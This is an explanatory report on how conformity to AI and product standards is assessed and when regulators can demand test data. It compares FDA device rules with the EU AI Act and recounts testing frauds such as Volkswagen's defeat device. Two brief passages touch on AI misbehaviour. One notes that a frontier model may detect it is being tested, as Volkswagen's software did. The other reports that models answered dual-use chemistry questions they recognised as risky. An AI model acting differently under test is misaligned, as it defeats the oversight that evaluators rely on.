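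The certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe or accurate, or that it was tested to a particular depth. Certificates for management systems normally run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year, and a developer may release several models in that time. All of them would come under the same certificate, even one that did badly in its tests, provided the company followed its procedures when deciding to release it. A buyer can learn a little more by asking for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. If the scope includes only the customer support department, the certificate doesn't cover how the company trains its models.

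An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring the presumption of conformity in Europe, but a certified company can probably reuse much of its paperwork, because an annex to the draft of EN 18286 sets out which clauses correspond to ISO/IEC 42001. The rest will probably need new work because ISO/IEC 42001 has different aims, which led the Commission to ask for a separate standard. The European draft on risk management, for example, excludes risks to the organisation itself and concentrates on harm to people.

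### Documents that explain how to test

The most general guide to testing is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), or TS 42119-2. It is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use for subjects still under technical development. It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and choose tests to match. If a model was trained on hospital records, for example, they might check whether the labels in the records were right, how the model handles unusual inputs, and whether its performance declines as the patients change over time.

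TS 42119-2 also describes coverage measures, which indicate how much of a system a set of tests has exercised, and explains how to document the testing. If two laboratories use it, a third should be able to read and compare their records. The two may still choose different tests, because they may judge the risks differently, and TS 42119-2 does not specify what result is good enough.

Other parts of the series are more relevant to frontier AI. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and Part 8 covers systems that generate text in response to a prompt. ISO/IEC describe Part 7 as guidance, so in its present form it could not support a presumption of conformity in Europe.

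The European telecommunications standards body, ETSI, has dealt with another problem, that an AI system may change soon after someone has assessed it. Its specification TS 104 008 describes "continuous auditing based conformity assessment". Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains the method, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider collects the requirements that apply to its system, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies, and combines them in a single specification.
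2. It translates them into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can check.
3. A trigger starts an assessment. This may be a date in the calendar or an event, such as an update to the model or a shift in the incoming data.
4. Software gathers evidence, including logs, test results, model parameters and samples of data, and compares the measurements with the thresholds.
5. A report gives the current conformity status for each requirement, with links to the evidence. Earlier reports stay on file.
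6. If something has failed, the provider corrects it, and the next cycle measures whether the correction worked.

In a hypothetical example, a bank decides that its lending model's approval rates for equally creditworthy men and women may differ by no more than two percentage points. The bank retrains the model in March, and the gap widens to 3.5 points. The update triggers an assessment, the model's status changes to nonconforming, and the bank fixes it within days. If the bank had audited the model only once a year, in January, the gap could have lasted ten months.

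But the bank chose the two points, and if it had chosen four, the retrained model would have conformed without any correction. The provider normally does the work in steps one and two, so an outside auditor needs to examine those choices before trusting the resulting status. Under ETSI's method, a provider can assess itself, but it can also give an external auditor access to the reports and evidence through a secure interface, and a certifier can base a certificate on the same stream of evidence.

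In the United States, work on testing frontier models takes place mainly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which isn't a regulator. In January 2026 NIST released a draft for comment, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. A benchmark is a standardised set of questions or tasks. The draft recommends practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, but doesn't set a passing score.

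NIST also houses the government's centre for evaluating AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the centre and released in October 2026. Its 600 chemistry questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Experts curated the questions, and Scale keeps them private.

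Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best model got about 67% right. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, models did not refuse more often when they rated a question as high in risk and low in benefit. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised it as potentially dual-use.

### No pass mark for dangerous capabilities

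None of these documents specifies how capable a frontier model may be in chemistry, biology or hacking before it counts as too dangerous to release. DualChem comes closest because it measures a relevant ability, but it sets no threshold for an acceptable score. A threshold would be hard to set, because a model that answers 67% of the questions is more useful to an honest chemist than one that answers 50%, and possibly more useful to a poisoner as well. Someone has to decide how much help to poisoners to tolerate for the sake of helping honest chemists. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

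The Commission could ask the European standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 it had not done so, according to the European Parliament's timeline. It instead points developers to the EU's Code of Practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The Parliament's researchers note that only harmonised standards bring the presumption of conformity.

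A request now would not produce a standard soon. The Commission first asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023 and cited the first one 41 months later. If it requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long, it would cite the first one in June 2030, and that standard, like the first for high-risk AI, might well concern management.

Writing standards quickly would be difficult where practice is not yet settled. In its request for standards on high-risk systems, the European Commission told the committees to reflect the state of the art, which it defined as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, and not necessarily research that is still experimental. A committee using the same definition could standardise how to log a test or report a score. It would find much less settled practice for measuring whether a model gives a novice real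 help towards a weapon, and no agreed figure for how much help is too much.

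## When must the data behind a declaration be handed over?

If a standard has no pass mark, a regulator who receives a declaration of conformity to it has to ask for the test results at some point. The FDA decides whether to ask based mainly on the standard. Under the EU's AI Act, the requirement depends mainly on what the system is for, and most providers of high-risk AI can sign their declaration without first showing the data to anyone. Under both sets of rules, an authority can still ask for the data later.

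### What a device maker sends and what it keeps

A maker that declares conformity to a recognised standard doesn't have to send test data with the declaration. But section 514(c)(3)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA request, at any time, the data the maker relied on. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA says it should make such requests only in certain cases. The guidance doesn't bind the agency, though, so a maker that gets a request outside those cases still has to answer it.

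The maker must keep every record that shows conformity, whether its own staff or an outside laboratory ran the tests. Under the quality rules that the FDA cited in 2018, these records belong to the device's design history file, which FDA inspectors may examine. A maker therefore can't refuse a request by saying that it discarded the results. If an outside laboratory ran the tests, the maker should give the laboratory's name, address and any accreditation, so the FDA knows where else to look.

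The maker must also finish testing before it signs. The FDA doesn't accept a declaration based on a promise that the device will conform by the time it goes on sale. It may accept such a promise outside a declaration in a few situations, and its webinar slides mention expiry dates and long-term tests. Otherwise, a firm that wanted to print a three-year shelf life on a sterile dressing might have to wait three years before applying.

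In the webinar, FDA (2018) explained why it can rely on a signed statement. Falsifying one is illegal, and according to the guidance, a maker that does so to obtain clearance commits a prohibited act even if it didn't mean to. The agency also relies on its rules for laboratory practice and quality systems, and on the accreditation of laboratories. These safeguards give an honest maker good reason to be careful, but they do less to deter a dishonest one that expects nobody to check the data. Even an honest maker may not know that its laboratory invented the results.

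### When the FDA asks for more

The maker should supply whatever the standard leaves open, whether a test method, an acceptance criterion or the reasons for a choice. If only the criterion is missing, the FDA also wants a summary of the results. It wants more than the bare declaration in these cases too:

- The standard describes a process, or gives guidelines for a broad range of devices. The FDA recommends a summary test report that includes results.
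- The maker tested something other than the device it will sell. It should justify any difference that may affect performance.
- The standard doesn't cover this type of device. The maker should explain why the standard is appropriate anyway.
- The maker departed from the standard. It then can't declare conformity at all, and should send the complete test report.

The FDA cites IEC 60601-1-2, on electromagnetic compatibility, as an example of a standard that lacks some of the necessary acceptance criteria. A laboratory can follow it to test an infusion pump under radio interference, but someone still has to decide how much the drug's flow rate may change before the pump fails. The FDA cites ISO 14971, on risk management, as an example of a standard too general for a declaration alone to be enough.

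Makers can submit less data as standards become more specific. The ISO 80369 series covers small connectors for liquids and gases in healthcare, and its third part covers only connectors for feeding tubes. Because that part sets acceptance criteria for one type of device, the FDA considers that it may support a declaration without the underlying data, provided the agency has recognised it. The existing documents on testing AI set no acceptance criteria, so they wouldn't support a declaration without data under the FDA's rule.

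A difference between the item tested and the item sold is easy to overlook, because the standard may be excellent and the results genuine. The FDA recommends doing most tests on the "final finished device", which has gone through every manufacturing step, including packaging and any sterilisation. Sterilising with radiation can make some plastics brittle, for example, so a tube tested for strength before sterilisation could seem stronger than the tube sold. The FDA's sample declaration includes a statement that the tested device did not differ from the device for sale. A maker may also base its declaration on data from a component's supplier, but the maker is responsible for their accuracy.

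These rules restrain the FDA's reviewers as well as the makers. Commenters on the draft guidance had asked the agency to make its data requests more consistent across its offices and to follow the least burdensome approach. A reviewer who finds a fault in a declaration now considers the maker's explanation and asks for more information if it is inadequate.

### How accredited laboratories reduce what makers submit

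The FDA's voluntary programme for accredited laboratories is called the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA). Makers can use it without an extra fee, and it works as follows:

1. The FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and the scheme's own specifications.
2. A laboratory that passes applies to the FDA for ASCA accreditation, which covers particular standards and test methods.
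3. A maker who uses that laboratory sends the FDA a declaration of conformity, a summary test report and a cover letter. The FDA doesn't intend to ask for further information about how the laboratory ran the tests.

The scheme covers electrical safety and biocompatibility (whether a device's materials harm the body). The FDA chose these standards because makers of many types of device use them and because they had often led reviewers to ask for more information.

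According to FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025*, the agency received 136 submissions with ASCA summary reports in 2025, up from 82 the year before. It asked for complete test reports once, and seven submissions had deficiencies. A January 2025 item listed in BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment'* describes a complaint from the device trade group, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, that reviewers were asking for full results in roughly 5% of premarket applications. The 2025 rate was below 1%, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. Reviewers may also have become more used to the summary reports, since the FDA now pairs reviewers with an ASCA expert to evaluate the testing in each submission.

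Fewer requests for data are an improvement only if the laboratories are reliable, and the FDA has begun to audit them. By the end of 2025 it had audited four of the 102 accredited laboratories. It withdrew two from the scheme and had not yet concluded the other two audits. The sample is small, and the FDA may have started with laboratories it had doubts about. But a reviewer with only a summary report probably could not have spotted the problems at the two withdrawn laboratories. The FDA also audits the accreditation bodies and reviews how they assessed a sample of their laboratories.

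The scheme became permanent in September 2023 but still uses the 2020 guidance from its pilot phase. In September 2024, the FDA published draft guidance that would replace it and add five biocompatibility test methods. The agency was still considering comments on the drafts when it wrote the 2025 annual report, and in May 2026 its *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA)* page listed only the 2020 documents as final. For declarations, the annual report still refers readers to the 2018 guidance.

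### Which AI providers may assess themselves

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the purpose of a high-risk system largely determines who must assess it before it goes on sale.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
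| Systems in the Act's other listed areas, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | The provider |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices | Whoever the product law requires |

The European Commission's *Article 43* page lists when the provider of a biometric system has no choice but to go to a notified body. The provider must do so if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available, if it has not fully applied the harmonised standard, or if common specifications exist and it has not used them. It must also do so if the Commission published a standard with a restriction, but then the notified body assesses only the restricted part. When police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

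Every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body when the duties begin in December 2027, unless the Commission cites standards beyond the one on quality management or writes common specifications.

Delay doesn't have this effect for hiring software, because the provider assesses its own software whether or not a standard exists. If the standards are late, the provider uses its own method. No outsider then checks the software, although the FDA would want a complete test report when there is no standard to declare conformity with. The EU's lawmakers evidently thought biometric systems were more dangerous, but a biased hiring tool can also do a lot of harm before anyone outside the company examines it.

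A provider that assesses itself follows Annex VI, which VDE, the German electrical engineering association, summarises as internal checks without a notified body. According to Standard Intelligence, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, its technical documentation against the Act's requirements for the system, and its design process and monitoring after sale against that documentation. The test data can stay inside the company throughout the procedure.

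The Digital Omnibus changed the rule for AI in products. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI Act's requirements for the system become part of that assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. But if the product law doesn't require an outside assessor, adding an AI safety component doesn't change that.

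### What a notified body can see

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes two examinations, one of the provider's quality management system and one of the technical documentation for the particular AI system. A notified body uses its rights to the data sets and to further evidence and tests when it examines the technical documentation. If it has exhausted all other reasonable means and still can't verify conformity, it can also make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters.

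In an invented example, a company sells software that estimates shoppers' moods from a shop's cameras. It reports that the software is right 80% of the time. The notified body looks through the test data and finds hardly any pictures of people wearing glasses. It asks the company to run a further test on such pictures, and the company reports 78%. The notified body suspects the company picked easy pictures, so it collects its own and finds that the software is right on 60% of them. It now has enough evidence to object without looking inside the model. It might need the model itself if the results kept changing for no visible reason, or if it suspected the software had memorised the test pictures.

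The provider may not have all the evidence, especially if it built the system on another company's AI model. The amended Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply. The FDA's rule on components instead holds device makers responsible for the accuracy of their suppliers' data, which gives them a similar reason to obtain good data.

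Small and mid-sized companies can submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The form shortens the initial documentation, but the notified body can still demand further evidence or tests.

### What authorities can demand after the sale

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that police products already on the market. Under Article 74, they can obtain a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data sets, as far as their task requires. They can obtain the source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess conformity and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. A company that assessed its own hiring software may therefore have to hand over the data, perhaps years after signing the declaration.

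The 2026 amendments did not change Article 74, but they also gave its powers to a second authority, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, as well as AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. For instance, it would supervise a hiring tool that a model developer built on its own model and sold. The Office is also responsible for any third-party assessment such a system needs before sale, and the Commission must entrust that work to a notified body. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models themselves.

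The amended text spells out how the AI Office can get hold of evidence:

- It can make a simple request for information, which the company may decline to answer. A misleading answer can still lead to a fine.
- It can order the company by formal decision to supply the information. If the company holds out, the Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.
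- It can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and data, and ask staff for explanations.
- It can order a company to give access to an AI system and explain it, and to preserve any data needed to assess compliance.

The AI Office may use many of these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. The order to preserve data could matter a great deal because a company can delete test logs in seconds.

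### What one self-assessment found

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed the emotion recognition software in RIOT, an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's facial expressions. They used a long catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, about six aspects of trustworthy AI. They had time to cover only two, reliability and fairness.

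The original software was no longer under development, so the team rebuilt its model so that they could change it. The model classified faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. It was right about 54% of the time, and an earlier assessment based on documentation had found nothing alarming in its accuracy. When the team tested the rebuilt model further, they found that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with the 25% it would have had by giving all four categories equal probability. The team could not assess fairness either, because the pictures came without information about race, gender or age. They used software to add these labels and found that most of the faces were white.

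The team then trained a larger model on more pictures, including some altered to simulate poor lighting or head coverings. They assessed it again and concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. It was right 68.19% of the time, against a minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 78.7%. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. It was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African-American people, a range the team considered acceptable.

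The detailed results are less reassuring than that conclusion. For people aged 70 and over, the new model was right only 45.61% of the time, well below the 60% minimum for the system as a whole. The team couldn't find more pictures of older people and said this group wasn't the installation's main audience, but acknowledged that other uses would require a solution before certification. The rise in confidence is also weak evidence of reliability. If the 78.7% is an average over all answers, the new model's confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy, whereas the old model's was far below its accuracy. The overall accuracy figures come from different sets of pictures, so the new model may not account for the whole improvement.

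Readers can make these criticisms because Autischer and colleagues published their results and code. A one-line declaration that the system met the criteria for reliability and fairness would have hidden the result for older people. The study also supports one of the FDA's reasons for asking for data, because the 60% minimum and the "acceptable" gaps between groups reflect choices that outsiders can judge only alongside the results.

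The exercise wasn't a conformity assessment under the AI Act, as the team stresses. The Fraunhofer catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, so meeting it brings no presumption of conformity, and completing it isn't the procedure required for an EU declaration. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Because emotion recognition counts as a biometric use, the provider couldn't use self-assessment under Article 43 until the necessary standards or common specifications exist.

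### Triggers the two regimes share

American device law and the AI Act have five triggers for closer scrutiny in common, although the consequences differ.

| Trigger | FDA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The standard is missing or leaves a gap | Wants the maker's criteria, an explanation, results or a complete report | Requires a notified body for biometric systems |
| The maker didn't follow the whole standard | Refuses a declaration and wants the complete report | Requires a notified body for biometric systems |
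| The evidence doesn't convince the assessor | Asks for additional information | The notified body demands more evidence or runs its own tests |
| The product differs from the one assessed | Wants a justification for the difference | The notified body assesses changes that could affect the compliance of a system it has certified |
| An authority decides to check | May request the data at any time | May demand documentation and data sets, and source code under conditions |

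The first four triggers depend on someone outside the company examining the declaration or the product before it goes on sale. An FDA reviewer does this whenever a manufacturer cites a standard in a premarket submission. No outsider does this for a hiring tool in the EU, so the company can be required to hand over its test data only under the last trigger, which may first require a complaint or an accident.

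## What has happened when test data went unchecked?

A false claim of conformity can last for years if nobody outside the company checks the evidence for it. Some laboratories have invented results. Companies have also misled regulators with genuine results, by designing a product around the test or not disclosing the tests it failed. No single check catches all of these practices. Comparing laboratory reports can expose copied data, but it won't reveal that a car runs cleanly only in the laboratory.

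### Laboratories that invented results

In February 2024 the FDA warned device makers that more and more outside laboratories were supplying data they had made up or copied from other devices' files. The agency's warning, *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), told makers to verify all data from outside laboratories themselves. Within weeks its inspectors visited two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and an institute of Soochow University in Suzhou that trades as SDWH. Both test whether the materials in a device harm living tissue.

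At Mid-Link, inspectors found studies in which many animals had gained exactly half a gram between weighings. When asked, the laboratory's president and a study director agreed that this wasn't possible. According to FDA's subsequent warning letter, *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), the study director explained that when the scale wouldn't settle, technicians took the previous day's weight and added a bit. Carelessness made other results worthless. Mid-Link had no record of calibrating its probes before using them in a test that looks for rises in rabbits' temperature of as little as half a degree. In a skin allergy test on guinea pigs, some of the bandages holding the test material in place had fallen off into the bedding.

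SDWH's technicians measured six samples in each group of a cell toxicity test, as its electronic files showed, but analysed and reported only five. According to FDA's *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024), the laboratory's quality assurance unit missed this because the "raw data" it audited were a transcription that left out the sixth reading. Technicians also tested samples from several studies on one plate, and for some studies the study director couldn't tell the inspectors which reading belonged to which sample.

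The FDA found the evidence of copying by analyzing test reports itself. Mid-Link's cell toxicity studies contained identical or nearly identical results from different dates, and different groups of guinea pigs had the same set of starting weights. In a letter of 26 February 2025, the FDA (2025) told Mid-Link that it would reject all the laboratory's study data until the laboratory had dealt with the problem. MedTech Dive reported that SDWH received a similar letter in May, again partly because of implausible guinea pig weights.

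FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* now lists a third Chinese laboratory under the same ban, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou. Its reports gave identical tissue findings for rabbits implanted with different device components, and some of its handwritten observations were identical across studies. The laboratory suggested that ISO 10993-6, the standard for implantation tests, didn't define the tissue scores clearly enough. The FDA (2026) replied that loose wording couldn't have caused these anomalies. Vague scoring rules would make pathologists disagree more often, so they are a poor explanation for identical findings.

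A device maker that hired one of these laboratories could have noticed the half-gram weight gains, but it saw only its own report, so it had little chance of noticing the copying, as the FDA concedes. The FDA could compare reports only because many makers had submitted them. If they had sent only declarations of conformity, the agency would have had nothing to compare, and its power to ask for the data later would have helped only if something else had made it suspicious.

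The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment in the United States, has made a similar allegation. In July 2026 it began proceedings against the laboratory Shenzhen STS, which appeared on about 4,100 applications. According to Mondaq's *FCC Launches First National Security Drone Revocation Proceeding, Separately Targets Test Lab* (2026), the laboratory had submitted duplicated data for at least 40 product IDs, and had used one test report for a smartphone, a car diagnostic system and wireless earbuds. The laboratory didn't dispute the duplication but attributed it to templates that staff had reused without editing. The FCC had tentatively concluded that the laboratory acted wilfully.

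Accreditation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The FDA's *Withdrawn ASCA Testing Laboratories* lists four laboratories that lost accreditation under ASCA, the agency's voluntary scheme, on the FDA's initiative between January 2024 and January 2026. Mid-Link and SDWH aren't on the list. All four laboratories are in China and tested electrical safety, and the FDA had concerns about the integrity of data from some of them. The agency tells manufacturers that using an accredited laboratory doesn't replace checking the data. ASCA may even make copying harder to detect, because its summary reports give the FDA less to compare, and the agency has audited only a few laboratories so far.

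A device with invented test results may still be harmless. Its material might have passed a real test, but nobody knows, and some of these devices have probably reached patients. In September 2024 the FDA said that affected devices might be on the market and that it was reviewing past submissions.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests without inventing measurements because its software turned the cars' emission controls fully on only during a test. The company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with this software in the United States. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A test is easy to recognise because a car on a laboratory's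 rollers follows a prescribed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the wheel. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued certificates of conformity for these vehicles, and the laboratory readings behind the certificates were real. Full access to the test records would have supported Volkswagen's claim, and so would a repeat of the official test at a second laboratory, because the software would have detected that test too. A repeat test by someone else is normally the strongest evidence a doubter can get, but it fails if the product behaves differently under test. Testers of frontier AI face a related difficulty, since a model may also detect that it is being tested.

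Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned them to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by roughly 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's results made it unlikely that faulty portable equipment explained the high readings, and showed that a diesel car could meet the limit outside the laboratory.

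The researchers published their results in 2014, but they didn't know about the software. It took the EPA and California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), more than a year of further tests and questions to get an admission. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall that didn't solve the problem. The road tests had revealed the discrepancy, but according to the notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted the truth only after the regulators made clear that they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* dates the admission to September 2015.

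Carmakers must test some of their cars after sale, and the EPA tests a few dozen vehicles a year itself, but neither programme had shown any sign of the fraud. A week after the notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests to look for such software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to three criminal charges, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* describes the scheme as a decade long.

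### A certified factory with the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that went to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as notified body, had audited and approved PIP's quality system. For years, PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files. French inspectors discovered this at the factory in 2010, after reports of ruptured implants had increased.

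TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. PIP's founder, whom a French court later sent to prison for fraud, told investigators that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from the auditors. The certifier didn't examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. An auditor who compared PIP's purchases of medical gel with its implant sales might have noticed that it was buying far too little gel. A laboratory could have analysed the gel from an implant bought on the market without relying on the factory's paperwork.

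Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the industrial silicone. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical device directive then in force required of a notified body. In Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (February 2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court left national law to determine when a patient could claim damages from a notified body that had failed in its duties.

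This rule has some merit. The directive let PIP choose among procedures, and PIP chose one based on its quality system, in which a certifier doesn't test every product. Treating every client as a suspected criminal would also make certification slow and expensive. But a duty that begins with evidence of a problem does little good if the certifier sees only what the company prepares for it, and PIP could avoid the extra checks by keeping the silicone hidden.

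National courts have since disagreed about the certifier's liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021 in a case brought by other women. EU lawmakers changed the rule in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices or of the production process. A company that hides its materials only when it expects an auditor now runs a real risk of being caught, although unannounced visits can be up to five years apart.

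### Tests that buyers never heard about

In June 2017, a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. It found that three of them had used real tests to mislead buyers, in different ways.

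Arconic made the cladding panels used at Grenfell. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Arconic sold them as flat sheets, which builders riveted in place, or folded into shallow boxes called cassettes, which the builders at Grenfell used. From 2005 Arconic had test data showing that the cassettes performed much worse in a fire than the riveted sheets. It didn't give those data to the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, which issued a certificate for the panels in 2008. The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger, but the company denies having misled anyone.

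Celotex made most of the insulation. A wall containing the product failed its first large-scale fire test. Celotex added fire-resisting boards at critical points for the second test, in 2014, and that wall passed. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, was complicit, and that its report didn't mention the boards. Buyers who read the whole report would therefore have believed that Celotex had tested an ordinary wall. They would have needed the photographs and drawings of the test rig, or a witness who had seen it, to find out about the boards.

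The third company, Kingspan, made a small part of the tower's insulation. Its product passed a large-scale test in 2005. Kingspan then changed the product but kept using the 2005 result to sell it, even though the new version had done badly in later tests. The FDA's rule that device makers must justify any difference between the item tested and the item sold addresses this problem, but only if the maker admits to the difference or somebody compares the two.

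Leaving out failures can make a poor product look reliable. Suppose a wall passes a fire test only one time in four because of small variations in how builders assemble it. If a company runs the test eight times, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90). The report of that pass may be accurate in every detail, but to judge it, a reader has to know how many other tests the company ran. A regulator that asks only for the data behind the declaration may receive only the data from the successful test.

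Laboratory staff can also omit results before a report is written. Eurofins, a large contract laboratory company, told the FDA that some analysts at its site in Horsham, Pennsylvania, had only in certain circumstances recorded the results of plates used to count microbes. BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins’ selective recording that 'compromises' data* reports that an inspector saw a microbiologist fail to write down results. Some of the plates had also cracked or dried out. Eurofins interviewed its analysts, reviewed some records and concluded that the results were valid. The FDA rejected this conclusion because the laboratory had already admitted that its records were unreliable and had no photographs of the plates, which can't be recounted once they are thrown away.

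### An experiment with auditors

These cases suggest that fraud is more likely when the company under assessment controls the person who checks it, but they don't prove it. PIP paid its certifier, for example, but so do thousands of honest companies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides better evidence from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

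Gujarat requires industrial plants with high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state pollution regulator. An auditor who reported honestly could lose the client. The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the team changed several things at once:

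- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these repeat measurements showed them to be.

Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate matter limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors also reported a suspiciously large number of plants just below the limit.

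Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups during the trial, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors. The plants in that group also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the plants that had polluted most. Their operators evidently expected the regulator to act on an honest report.

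Because the researchers assigned plants at random, they can credit these effects to the package as a whole. They can't say how much each part contributed, since no group of plants had central payment without randomly assigned auditors, or repeat measurements without central payment. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the rest, so comparing the two years gives some indication of its effect, but other things may also have changed. The trial doesn't prove that central payment alone keeps auditors honest, whether they audit factories or AI developers, because the repeat measurements may have produced most of the effect.

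A second experiment in Gujarat suggests that simply adding more checks may achieve little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports that doubling the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants raised compliance only slightly. The regulator's staff had already been good at picking the worst polluters to inspect, so the extra random visits found fewer of the extreme violations for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Random checks are good for measuring how common a problem is, but a regulator with few inspectors may catch more offenders by inspecting those it suspects.

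### How common are false claims?

The cases of Volkswagen, PIP and Grenfell show how a claim can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often claims fail, because newspapers and public inquiries investigate products that have hurt people or whose makers deceived regulators. Most products sold under a declaration of conformity never turn out to be unsafe, and a regulator that demanded full test records for all of them would spend most of its time reading the records of those products.

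Market surveillance gives a better idea, though still a rough one. In 2023 the European Chemicals Agency reported that national authorities had checked more than 2,400 products, mostly consumer goods, for restricted chemicals, and that about 18% did not comply with the law. Among electrical products such as chargers, cables and headphones, the figure was 52%, mainly because of lead in the solder. Most of the products passed, but a failure rate of nearly one in five is too high to take conformity for granted.

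That figure could overstate or understate the problem. Inspectors often choose products that they expect to fail, which makes the market look worse than it is. A breach also isn't necessarily a serious danger. Lead in solder, for example, matters more to the people who recycle headphones than to those who wear them. But inspectors find only the breaches they test for. Volkswagen's cars passed the official test for years, and a survey based on that test would have counted them all as compliant.

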